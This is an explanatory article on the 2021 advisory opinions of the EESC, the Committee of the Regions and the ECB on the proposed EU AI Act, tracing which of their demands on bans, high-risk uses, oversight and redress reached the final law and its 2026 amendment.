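# Advisory opinions of EU bodies on the proposed AI Act, 2021

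## The 2021 proposal and the bodies asked for advice

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the member states, amended the proposal and adopted it in 2024. In 2021, three other EU bodies gave formal opinions on the Commission's text: the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) in September, and the European Committee of the Regions (CoR) and the European Central Bank (ECB) in December. The opinions did not bind the legislators. Some of what the three bodies asked for is now in the law, but others had usually asked for the same things, so their influence is hard to establish just by comparing the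 texts.

### What the Commission proposed

Gstrein (2022), in *European AI Regulation*, counts 85 articles and nine annexes in the proposal and finds that it emphasises harmonisation, risk management and transparency. Many observers had expected a law built around human rights, like the EU's data protection law. The legal basis reflects the proposal's emphasis. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws to support the single market. It used Article 16, on personal data, only for specific rules such as the limits on biometric identification by the police.

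The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Article 5 banned four practices: harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques, harmful exploitation of weaknesses that come with age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places. Social scoring means rating people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or personal traits, with harmful consequences for them. The police could use real-time identification in public places only to search for victims of crime, avert an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or find suspects of serious offences. Each use needed authorisation from a court or an independent authority, though in urgent cases the authorisation could come afterwards.

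Most of the text dealt with high-risk AI systems, which could enter the market only if they met set requirements. Annex III listed most of these uses, including recruitment, decisions on asylum and visas, and credit scoring (estimating how likely a person is to repay a loan). The requirements covered training data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. They applied mainly to the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service. Those who use a system professionally, called "users" in the proposal and "deployers" in the final law, had fewer duties.

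The proposal required a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system met the requirements, before the system could be marketed. Providers could do this assessment themselves for nearly all the uses in Annex III. The European Commission (2021) told the EESC in written replies that independent checks would apply only to remote biometric identification and to AI built into products that already needed such checks under product safety law. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a developer about €6,000 to €7,000, or 4 to 5 per cent of the average cost of a system.

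The proposal set lighter transparency duties that applied whether or not a system was high-risk. People had to be told when they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Anyone publishing a deepfake had to label it.

The proposal left enforcement to the member states. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, Article 59 required each state to designate national competent authorities, including market surveillance authorities, which check systems on the market or in use and can order their correction or withdrawal. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, with the Commission in the leading role, would advise them.

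### Why these three bodies

The EESC has 326 members in three groups: employers, workers and "various interests", which covers consumer, farming and other civil society organisations. Parliament and the Council had to consult it, because Article 114 lets them pass single-market law only "after consulting the Economic and Social Committee".

There was no such duty to consult the CoR, whose members are regional and local politicians such as mayors and councillors. The treaty requires its opinion in fields like transport, education and public health, but not for a law under Article 114. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a note of 15 June with the same title as the proposal, acknowledged this but recommended asking the CoR anyway, because the law could affect public and private bodies below the national level.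 The invitation was a political choice, but the reasoning was sound because municipalities also buy and run AI systems.

The European Central Bank (2021) based its right to give an opinion on Articles 127(4) and 282(5) of the treaty, which require the ECB to be consulted on proposed EU acts within its field. The proposal fell within that field because the ECB, besides setting monetary policy, supervises the euro area's banks for financial soundness, a task known as prudential supervision. The proposal made a bank's financial supervisor also the market surveillance authority for its AI systems, and a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law, named the ECB as a possible authority. The proposal also made the conformity assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems part of the regular supervisory review. The ECB's Governing Council, made up of the six members of the Executive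 Board and the governors of the euro area's national central banks, adopted the opinion.

### The opinions against the legislative calendar

| Body | Consultation | Request | Adoption | Publication in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EESC | Compulsory under Article 114 | Parliament, 7 June 2021; Council, 15 June 2021 | 22 September 2021 | 22 December 2021 |
| CoR | Optional | 24 June 2021 | 2 December 2021 | 28 February 2022 |
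| ECB | Required where a proposal falls within its field | Council, 3 November 2021 | 29 December 2021 | 11 March 2022 |

The Council's request to the EESC was routine. According to the Council of the European Union's *Consultation of the European Economic and Social Committee by the Council* (2021), the secretariat gave governments from 10 June until noon on 15 June to comment, and silence counted as consent. The EESC's *KI-Verordnung* (2021), the German version of its opinion, records that the plenary adopted the opinion by 225 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Catelijne Muller was the EESC's rapporteur, the member who drafts an opinion and guides it to adoption. Guido Rink, a member of the municipal executive of Emmen in the Netherlands, was the CoR's rapporteur.

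Governments worked on the text without waiting for all three opinions. On 12 October 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the European Union asked member states for written comments on the first 29 articles within two weeks, and 18 replied. From these comments and the discussions in the Council, the presidency drafted a first partial compromise on the scope, the definitions, the bans and the list of high-risk uses (Articles 1 to 7 and Annexes I to III). It circulated this draft at the end of November, two months after the EESC's vote but days before the CoR's and a month before the ECB's opinion. The ECB's opinion can therefore hardly have influenced the changes in that draft.

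Parliament started later, so all three opinions were available to the members who drafted its position. Its internal market and civil liberties committees led the work, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as joint rapporteurs. They presented their draft report in April 2022, and the European Commission counted more than 3,000 amendments to it.

According to the European Sources Online chronology, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023. The two reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force 20 days later.

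Nearly two years passed between the last of the three opinions and the political deal, and the proposal changed in that time. Article 1 of the final law lists rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Article 1 of the proposal, as reproduced in the Council of the European Union's table for governments' comments, has no such item. The three bodies therefore had no draft of a substantial part of the AI Act to comment on in 2021.

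### What an advisory opinion can do

Parliament and the Council must consult the EESC and give it time to answer. The treaty lets them set a deadline of at least one month, after which they may proceed without an opinion. They need not follow the advice or explain why they reject it, but if they skipped a compulsory consultation, a court could annul the law for breach of an essential procedural requirement. Nobody was obliged to consult the CoR on the AI Act, so it had no comparable leverage.

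The treaty also requires EU laws to refer to the opinions that it makes compulsory. The opening lines of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) cite the opinions of the EESC, the ECB and the CoR, in that order, with a footnote to the Official Journal for each. The wording is the same for the optional opinion as for the compulsory ones, so a reader cannot tell from the citations how much weight any of them carried. The law firm Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), which reproduces the text of January 2024, shows that the citation of the ECB's opinion came from Parliament's negotiating position.

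Citations of this kind are evidence that a procedure was followed. Parliament and Council again cited opinions from the same three bodies when they amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025. They cited an EESC opinion of 18 March, a CoR opinion of 7 May and an ECB opinion (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). This time the ECB had decided to give its opinion on its own initiative (European Central Bank, 2026).

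### How to judge influence

The obvious way to test whether a demand influenced the law is to compare it with the final text. If the law did not change, the demand failed. If the law did change, the demand may have helped, but so may any of the 18 governments or the 3,000 amendments. Wording can help identify the source. The European Committee of the Regions' *European approach to artificial intelligence* (2021) sets its amendments in a column next to the Commission's text, so readers can check whether the legislators adopted a phrase or only arrived at a similar idea. An unusual phrase would be good evidence of borrowing, but a shared idea is weak evidence, particularly if it was already in wide circulation.

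The Commission's written replies are more direct because they answer the EESC's points one by one. They prove that officials dealt with the advice and give reasons for refusing it. But the Commission no longer controlled the text. When the EESC asked for a way for people harmed by AI to complain and seek redress, the Commission pointed to remedies in existing law. The AI Act nonetheless allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to a market surveillance authority. A demand the Commission refused could therefore still succeed, though not necessarily because of the EESC.

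The EESC and the CoR also publish accounts of their own impact. Both have an interest in taking credit, so these accounts are most useful when they point to something an outsider can check, such as a meeting with a rapporteur, an amendment tabled by a member of Parliament, or a text that cites the opinion as its source. Without such evidence, their claim that the final law reflects their position rests only on the similarity between the opinion and the law.

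The main rival source for the same requests is *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), which is older than the other three opinions. The Commission asked the EU's data protection authorities for advice on 22 April 2021, the day after the proposal, and they adopted the opinion on 18 June. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. Their opinion was also advisory. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union mention it in recital 180, the last before the articles, and explain in recital 3 that the use of Article 16 made it appropriate to consult the EDPB.

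The EDPB and EDPS wanted stricter rules than the Commission on nearly every contested point. They called for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces, in any context, whether by face, gait, keystrokes or any other biometric sign. They also sought bans on inferring emotions and on using biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. They wanted social scoring to be illegal for private companies as well as public authorities. They asked for independent third parties to assess every high-risk system in advance, for data protection authorities to become the national supervisors, and for the law to spell out the rights and remedies of the people affected.

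Parts of this list are now law. The ban on social scoring now covers private actors as well as public authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act* also lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics, as prohibited practices. But police may still use live biometric identification in exceptional cases, and most providers of Annex III systems still assess their own compliance.

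Social scoring shows how hard it is to trace a change in the proposal to one opinion. The EESC asked for the ban to cover private organisations, and the ban was extended to them, but the data protection authorities had made the same demand three months earlier. Without further evidence, the EESC can claim at most to have added support. The authorities' earlier demand may not have caused the change either, since governments and members of Parliament could see for themselves that private companies can also score people.

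The EDPB and EDPS have a better claim to have influenced the final law on a narrower point. The proposal exempted foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under law enforcement agreements with the EU. The EDPB and EDPS warned in their joint opinion that public authorities in the EU could get round the law by relying on high-risk systems run by such partners. The final Article 2(4) keeps the exemption only where the foreign partner provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. This change addresses their objection, but it doesn't prove that legislators made it because of the joint opinion.

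## What the Economic and Social Committee asked for

In an opinion drafted by Catelijne Muller of the workers' group, the EESC broadly welcomed the proposal but asked two questions about the proposal's method of sorting AI by risk: whether the requirements for high-risk systems would protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether AI should take over decisions at all in areas such as policing and the courts. The Commission rejected all the main demands in its written replies, but the final law meets several of them, at least in part.

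### The definition of AI

The proposal counted software as AI if its developers had used a method listed in Annex I, such as machine learning, logic-based reasoning or statistical estimation, and if it produced outputs like predictions or decisions for goals that people had set. The EESC pointed out that AI scientists disputed the list because it included techniques they did not consider AI and left out important ones. It wanted to delete the annex and define AI as software that automatically generates such outputs for human-defined objectives. The European Commission replied that the annex was necessary for legal certainty and that it could update the list itself as technology changed.

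The final law has no list of techniques, as the EESC had asked, but it does not use the EESC's replacement definition. Article 3(1), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* reproduces, describes a "machine-based system" that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", for "explicit or implicit objectives". Read literally, the EESC's version would cover a spreadsheet formula that recommends a loan amount, whereas the inference test leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people. The final wording closely follows the definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in November 2023. Parliament and the Council had both dropped the annex listing techniques from their negotiating positions, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets side by side with the Commission's text.

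### Does a high-risk label make a use acceptable?

The EESC's most general objection concerned Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. As the EESC read the proposal, the Commission listed a dangerous use instead of banning it when the use benefited society and requirements could reduce the remaining risk. The EESC doubted that some of the listed uses met either condition, and feared that listing contested practices would make them look legitimate and normal. Its press release *AI in Europe* gave the example of exam software that tracks students' eye movements, keystrokes and background noise. Muller made the same point about the courts in November 2021, at a summit the EESC held with Parliament. According to the EESC's *Protect workers, support small businesses and safeguard fundamental rights in AI legislation*, Muller warned of "normalising all sorts of AI that we are not ready for".

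The EESC also thought the requirements were incomplete because the proposal left out five that the Commission's expert group had included in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI: human agency, privacy, fairness, explainability, and social and environmental wellbeing. A system could therefore be accurate and well documented and still undermine the presumption of innocence or the right to strike. The EESC wanted the five added, along with a rule for cases where the provider can see that meeting every requirement will not reduce the risk enough.

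There is a good case for regulating such uses instead. Taking a use off the high-risk list does not stop it, but only frees the provider from testing and documenting the system. A ban may also stop useful applications. The European Commission mentioned emotion recognition that helps blind or autistic people, and software that checks the age of video gamers. It added that data protection and anti-discrimination law already covered privacy and bias, and that it had found no practical way to turn environmental and social wellbeing into enforceable duties. Recital 41 of the proposal also stated that high-risk status did not make a use lawful under other laws. The Commission therefore had the stronger legal argument. But the EESC was predicting how buyers and officials would interpret the list, and neither side offered evidence on that.

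Parliament and the Council kept the list of high-risk systems in Annex III and made it longer. They answered the complaint about exam surveillance by adding software that monitors students for cheating, which gives it the high-risk label that the EESC distrusted. They did not turn the five missing principles into a set of new requirements. Article 82 lets authorities act against a system that meets every requirement and still poses a risk, but the proposal already had such a clause, and it applies only once a system is on the market.

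The EESC objected that software used by police and border authorities casts suspicion on people because they share an address, income level, nationality or circle of friends with convicted criminals. It did not ask for a ban. The Commission thought high-risk status was enough. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act now bans predictions, based solely on profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime.

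Although the EESC had doubts about the list of high-risk AI, it wanted some additions, including telecommunications infrastructure. It also wanted to add AI that decides who is eligible for essential private services. The proposal covered only credit scoring, and the Commission had not found enough evidence of high risk in other private services. The final Annex III adds risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, which Parliament and the Council had sought, but it still does not cover tenant-screening software used by private landlords.

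### Manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the proposal banned AI that used subliminal techniques, which work below awareness, in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The EESC thought this was too narrow because AI often selects the people to target rather than supplying the subliminal message, and because the harm may be political, such as changing how people vote. It proposed banning any AI system that distorts behaviour in a way likely to harm fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission replied that the ban already covered hidden micro-targeting. It said it had kept the ban narrow to give companies legal certainty, and that other laws, such as the one on unfair commercial practices, would deal with lesser harms.

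The final text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The harm must be "significant" but no longer has to be physical or psychological, so a financial loss can count. The ban does not mention democracy or the rule of law, and it requires harm to a person or group, so it probably would not cover a campaign that sways an election without seriously harming anyone in particular. Most of the new wording comes from Parliament's position of June 2023, and little of it resembles the EESC's draft.

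The EESC asked for the same extension of Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission refused for the same reasons. The ban now also covers any significant harm, and protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation as well as their age or disability.

### Social scoring

The EESC wanted the ban on social scoring to apply "irrespective of the actor performing the scoring". It argued that a ban covering only public authorities could let the practice spread to other areas of life, such as the workplace. The Commission defended the limit by citing public authorities' special power and the scale of their systems, which can affect an entire population. Those are reasons to worry more about governments, but they hardly justify letting companies do the same thing. The ban, in Article 5(1)(c), now applies to everyone, a change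 that Parliament, the Council and the data protection authorities had also sought.

The EESC also proposed a test to separate social scoring from acceptable evaluation. In the press release, Muller said evaluation becomes social scoring when information "is not reasonably relevant or proportionate" to the assessment. The Commission replied that the two conditions in its proposal already made such a distinction, and the adopted Act keeps them almost unchanged. A score is illegal if it leads either to bad treatment in a context unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour.

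The two tests overlap but can give different results. Suppose an employer marks down warehouse workers for how they chat in the canteen. The data come from the workplace and the employer uses them there, so the first condition does not apply, and the workers would have to show that the treatment was unjustified or disproportionate. Under the EESC's test, they would only have to show that canteen talk is irrelevant to warehouse work. The EESC therefore got the wider ban but not the test it proposed for deciding what the ban covers.

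### Biometric and emotion recognition

The EESC pointed out that the proposal's ban covered live identification by the police but not identification from recordings, any use by private companies, or systems that judge people's behaviour or mood from their facial expressions, gait, body temperature or heart rate. It said that judging people this way was extremely invasive and had no sound scientific basis.

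It asked for four bans:

- automated recognition of biometric features such as face, gait or voice, except to confirm identity in specific circumstances, for example at the door of a secure area
- automated recognition of behavioural signals
- sorting people by biometrics into groups based on ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or other protected grounds
- inferring emotions, behaviour, intentions or traits, except in very specific cases such as some medical uses

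The EESC described these demands as broadly in line with those of the data protection authorities, but the ban it sought on biometric recognition went further because it also covered places closed to the public.

In reply, the European Commission relied mainly on existing law. The EU's general data protection law already prohibits, in principle, the use of biometric data to identify people outside policing, and police need a legal basis for it. The Commission thought live identification deserved a special ban because it can make a whole population feel watched and leaves little time to correct mistakes. It saw good uses for emotion recognition and biometric sorting, so it thought it enough to tell people when a system was analysing them.

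The legislators chose a position between the two. Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and recital 44 repeats the doubt about its scientific basis. Elsewhere the Act permits emotion recognition as a high-risk use, even when police or border guards use it as a lie detector. Article 5(1)(g) bans biometric sorting by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender and age are not on that list, so the Commission's age check for gamers remains possible.

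Article 5(1)(h) of the final Act still allows police to identify people live in exceptional cases. Identifying people from recordings is classed as high-risk, and police generally need authorisation to use it when searching for a suspect. Parliament had wanted to ban all live identification in public places, as well as emotion recognition in policing and border control. The EESC therefore had Parliament's support for much of its list, and the limits of the final bans owe more to the compromise between Parliament and the Council than to the EESC's opinion.

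### Decisions reserved for people

The EESC's most distinctive demand was that the legislators reserve certain decisions for humans where they have a moral side and serious legal or social effects. It named the courts, policing, social services, healthcare, housing, finance, employment and education. Since 2017 it had argued for a "human-in-command" approach, in which AI supports human judgement and does not replace it. It thought the proposal instead assumed that AI could largely take over a decision once the system met the requirements.

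The Commission answered that high-risk systems would need human oversight, and that laws for each sector normally determine who makes a decision. For example, only a judge can issue a judgment. The argument is convincing for courts but less so for housing or recruitment, where often no such law exists. General data protection law does restrict decisions based solely on automated processing, but with exceptions.

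The AI Act contains no general list of decisions reserved for humans. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges but should not replace them, though recitals do not create duties of their own. One narrow binding rule bars police from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of remote biometric identification.

The EESC had more success with its requests about the workers who oversee AI systems. It wanted them to receive training and to be able to override a system without fear of demotion or dismissal. It also wanted employers to involve workers and their representatives in decisions about AI. The European Commission agreed that training was necessary but left protection against reprisals to labour law. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives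 before using a high-risk system at work, which is much weaker than the involvement the EESC wanted.

### Independent assessment

The EESC wanted independent third parties to assess every high-risk system. It feared that if providers checked their own compliance, they would reduce complicated requirements to a list of yes-or-no questions. The Commission objected that notified bodies, the organisations that carry out independent checks, did not yet have the capacity. It preferred thorough self-assessment, a public database of high-risk systems and strong enforcement afterwards.

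The Commission's view prevailed, although the data protection authorities had made the same demand as the EESC. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems in every area of Annex III except biometrics. For biometric systems, the European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers choose between internal control and a notified body if they have fully applied harmonised standards, the technical norms that show how to comply with an EU law. Other providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body. The Commission may extend outside assessment to other areas later.

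AI in regulated products follows the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Jacobs and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that this reliance on product law gives too little attention to risks specific to AI. The 2026 amendment confirmed the reliance. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), if the product law does not require an outside assessment, manufacturers need not choose one just because a product contains a high-risk AI component.

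### Complaints and redress

The EESC wanted a complaints and redress procedure for people and organisations harmed by AI, because the requirements could not prevent all harm. The Commission refused, but the legislators created a right to complain, without the redress. Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85 Right to Lodge a Complaint with a Market Surveillance Authority*, requires authorities to take complaints into account in their surveillance work, but gives complainants no compensation and no right to have a decision reversed. The official reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, is that other laws already provide remedies, which is also what the Commission had told the EESC.

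Parliament and the Council also wanted a right to complain. Parliament wanted people to be able to take the authority to court as well, but the final text does not provide for this. Article 86 does entitle people to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. On compensation, the Commission had told the EESC that it would adapt liability rules to AI. It proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, although a new product liability directive, adopted in 2024, covers defective software.

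The right to complain also depends on authorities acting on complaints. In early 2026, a year after the bans in Article 5 took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of the bans. The 2026 amendment may help a little, since it allows the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, to act on complaints about the systems it supervises.

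### Systems already in use

The EESC worried that companies would rush systems into use before the law applied to avoid having to comply. It therefore wanted the law to cover systems already in use, including AI in the EU's large databases for borders, policing and asylum. The European Commission called retroactive rules disproportionate and, in many cases, technically impossible to follow. It noted that the bans and transparency duties would apply to old systems, and that the other rules would apply to those systems once they were significantly changed.

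The final Article 111 keeps this principle but adds deadlines for the public sector. Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. AI components that were in service in the large EU databases before 2 August 2027 must comply by the end of 2030.

The 2026 amendment widened the gap for private users. The 2024 law exempted unchanged high-risk systems marketed before 2 August 2026. The exemption now covers those marketed before the high-risk rules start to apply, a date the same amendment postponed. Until then, a company can sell recruitment software to private employers, and the software stays exempt unless the company significantly changes its design. The EESC had warned about a rush to market before the rules applied, and the amendment gives companies more time for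 it.

### The EESC's second opinion, in 2026

The EESC returned to the subject in March 2026 with an opinion on the Digital Omnibus that was more favourable to business in tone. Heiko Willems, from the employers' group, was the rapporteur this time, and Angelo Pagliara was co-rapporteur. The EESC welcomed simplification but warned against lowering the safeguards in the AI Act. Pagliara asked for workers' representatives to be involved whenever employers introduce AI.

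The EESC's *Digital Omnibus* recommends tying the deadlines for high-risk systems to the availability of standards and the capacity of notified bodies. The EESC now accepts notified bodies' lack of capacity as a reason for delay, although the Commission had used it as an argument against the EESC in 2021. The published key points of *Digital Omnibus* do not repeat the demand for third-party assessment of every high-risk system.

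A provider can assess its own system as not high-risk even though it falls within an area of Annex III. The Commission had proposed to end the duty to register such systems in the EU database, while the EESC wanted transparency towards national authorities. The adopted amendment leaves this duty in Article 49 unchanged, so these providers must still register.

| Demand in 2021 | AI Act after the 2026 amendment | Result |
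|---|---|---|
| Delete the list of AI techniques | No list; definition close to the OECD's | Met |
| Ban harmful manipulation, including harm to rights and democracy | Covers deception and any significant harm to people; democracy not mentioned | Partly met |
| Extend the social scoring ban to private bodies | Applies to everyone, without the EESC's relevance test | Met |
| Ban most biometric and emotion recognition | Bans for work, education, some biometric sorting and most live police use | Partly met |
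| Reserve certain decisions for humans | No general rule | Refused |
| Treat access to essential private services as high-risk | Life and health insurance added | Partly met |
| Third-party assessment of all high-risk systems | Self-assessment for most of Annex III | Refused |
| Complaints and redress | Right to complain, but no new right to compensation | Partly met |
| Cover systems already in use | Deadlines in 2030 for the public sector; unchanged private systems exempt | Partly met |

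## What the Committee of the Regions asked for

The Committee of the Regions (CoR) spoke for municipalities and regions, which the AI Act would regulate because they use AI to deal with residents. Its opinion, drafted by Guido Rink, contains 31 amendments and 25 policy points. The central complaint is that the proposal did not refer to local and regional authorities. The CoR accepted that the EU should legislate, and asked for a local role in supervision and more openness towards the public. On social scoring and public benefits, however, it wanted public authorities to have more freedom in some cases than the Commission had proposed.

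### A role for cities and regions

The European Committee of the Regions wanted local authorities to help monitor AI systems and to contribute formally to the Commission's evaluations of the law. It argued that many authorities use the same AI systems for similar tasks, and that private companies design most of them. A company that checks its own system must interpret the law, and its interpretation then affects every municipality that buys the system.

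Its most specific demand was that police consult the local or regional authority before using live face recognition in a public place, or inform the authority immediately if there was no time. The CoR argued that these authorities are responsible for managing public spaces. It did not ask for a veto, and it left the proposal's exceptions for police use in place. Consultation could give councillors a chance to object to an excessive operation, but it would also increase the risk of a leak.

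The legislators did not include this demand. Under Article 5, police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use, but not the municipality. Member states that allow live recognition write their own detailed rules, so they could still require consultation.

The CoR also wanted local authorities to carry out supervisory or enforcement tasks where a member state thought this appropriate. The amendment would have changed little, because the proposal already let each state choose its authorities. Article 70 of the final law also leaves this choice to each state and doesn't mention local government. It requires the authorities to be independent and impartial, which could be difficult for a municipality checking systems it uses itself.

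The CoR also wanted the European AI Board to be able to invite regional and local authorities to its meetings. Article 65 lets the Board invite national and EU authorities, bodies and experts, so a city official could probably attend only as an expert.

Elsewhere in the AI Act, Articles 57, 95 and 96 concern local government, but none of them gives local authorities a say in how others use AI in their area. Article 57 allows regional and local regulatory sandboxes, where developers test AI under an authority's supervision. Article 95 lets deployers draw up voluntary codes of conduct, so a municipality can write one for the AI it uses, as the CoR had asked. Article 96 requires the Commission to pay particular attention to the needs of local public authorities when it writes guidelines, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps that duty.

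### Telling people about AI

The proposal required providers of high-risk systems to give information to professional users, but contained no general rule requiring anyone to inform the people affected. The CoR proposed a new Article 13b under which these people would be informed in an accessible and comprehensible way and could find public information about the system's use. The amendment did not specify who had to inform them.

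Article 26(11) of the final law requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make decisions about them, or to help make those decisions. Separate rules apply to the police. Article 86 goes further than the CoR had asked by letting people demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision. They can do so if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The CoR had asked for a "comprehensible explanation" of how a system works, but mainly for its professional users. Parliament's position of June 2023 included both the right to be told and the right to an explanation.

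The 2026 amendment postponed the duty in Article 26(11) to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right can have little effect before the same date, because the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

The CoR had less success with chatbots and other AI that interacts with people. It wanted to delete the exception to disclosure for cases where it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, arguing that disclosure should not depend on how someone interprets a situation. It said there should be "no exceptions", although its amendment kept one for AI used to detect and investigate crime. Article 50(1) retains the exception for cases that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Some residents who contact a municipality may not fit that description. Under Recital 132, providers should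 consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but the recital is not binding.

### What the public can check

The CoR wanted providers to publish a summary of the conformity assessment, together with the EU declaration of conformity, in which a provider states that its system meets the requirements. It also wanted the instructions for use to be public.

The proposal already covered much of this. Article 60 set up a public database of Annex III systems, and Annex VIII required providers to upload the declaration and the instructions, except instructions for systems used in policing, migration and border control. The summary would have been new, as would publishing declarations for AI in products such as medical devices, which the database did not cover.

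A summary would have been useful because a declaration gives only the provider's conclusion and does not show outsiders how the provider tested the system. That information matters most when no independent body has checked the work. The final law does not require a summary.

The proposed database would have shown which systems were available, but not which authorities used them. The legislators filled this gap with Article 49, which now requires public authorities to register their use of most Annex III systems, although entries on policing, migration and border control are not public. Residents will therefore be able to find out whether their municipality uses a listed system, which is part of the public information that the CoR wanted in Article 13b.

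### From ethical assessment to fundamental rights

Amendment 24 would have required everyone who uses a high-risk system professionally to make an ethical assessment before using it. They would have had to state their purpose, the values involved and how they had weighed those values, and then assess the system's actual effects on people and society throughout its life.

The CoR left the choice of values open because people disagree about ethics. That would have made the duty hard to enforce, since a council could have complied by writing that it valued speed more than privacy and explaining why. The amendment also did not require users to send the assessment to an authority.

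Article 27 of the AI Act instead requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. According to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, this duty applies to public authorities and to those who use AI to assess creditworthiness or set insurance prices. It also covers private organisations that provide public services. Everyone covered must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it may cause, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

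This assessment is narrower than the one the CoR asked for but easier to check. Most private employers do not have to carry one out, even when they use high-risk recruitment software. Parliament had wanted nearly all deployers of Annex III systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights, which was closer to the CoR's position on who should be covered.

The 2026 amendment makes the assessment less work. Deployers can refer to a data protection impact assessment they have already made, or copy parts of it, and the AI Office must provide a template. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, along with the other rules for Annex III systems.

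### Social scoring by public authorities

The CoR considered social scoring a major risk to human rights, but it would have split the Commission's ban into two. The first part, which was stricter than the proposal, would have barred public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness for general purposes, even without proof of harm. The second would have banned scoring for a specific purpose, using data from a related context, only if it both lacked human oversight and led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment.

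The second rule was weaker than the Commission's, which banned such treatment whether or not a person oversaw the scoring. A city that scored its social housing tenants on complaints from neighbours and evicted some over trivial matters would break the Commission's rule. Under the CoR's rule, it could defend itself by showing that an official had supervised the system.

Rink wanted stronger safeguards, but also spoke in a European Committee of the Regions press release of retaining the possibility "to use AI with human oversight for better service provision". The Commission's text, however, banned only scoring with certain harmful consequences. The final ban makes no exception for human oversight.

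### When is benefits software high-risk?

Annex III of the proposal covered AI that public authorities use to "evaluate" whether people are eligible for benefits and services. The European Committee of the Regions wanted to change "evaluate" to "evaluate and decide on", because it thought a "mere analytical and theoretical assessment" of a claim did not entail a high risk.

A benefits office might receive 1,000 claims a month but have time to examine only 100 closely. Software ranks the claims by how likely they are to be unfounded, and caseworkers examine the top 100 and decide. The software is high-risk under the Commission's wording because it evaluates eligibility, but probably not under the CoR's, because the caseworkers decide. In that case, the provider would not have to meet the requirements on data quality and documentation. The CoR's own rules on informing people and assessing ethics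 would not apply either, since they covered only high-risk systems.

Yet the ranking determines who is investigated. If the software wrongly places single parents near the top, more of them will face delays and questions, even if every caseworker is fair. This danger was well known in Rink's own country, the Netherlands, where the tax authority had used a model to select childcare benefit claims for officials to check. Nationality was one of the risk factors in the model. The government resigned in January 2021 over the wider benefits scandal.

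The CoR's Amendment 21 would have guaranteed human involvement and a "diligent decision-making process" whenever AI took decisions on public benefits or credit. This is hard to combine with the narrower definition of high-risk benefits software. If human involvement means that the caseworker decides, a system that complies with Amendment 21 no longer decides anything and is no longer high-risk. If the software still counts as deciding when an official merely approves its result, it remains high-risk, but an authority could change that by giving the official a slightly larger role. The guarantee would not help people whom the software wrongly ranks near the top, because a caseworker already decides their claims.

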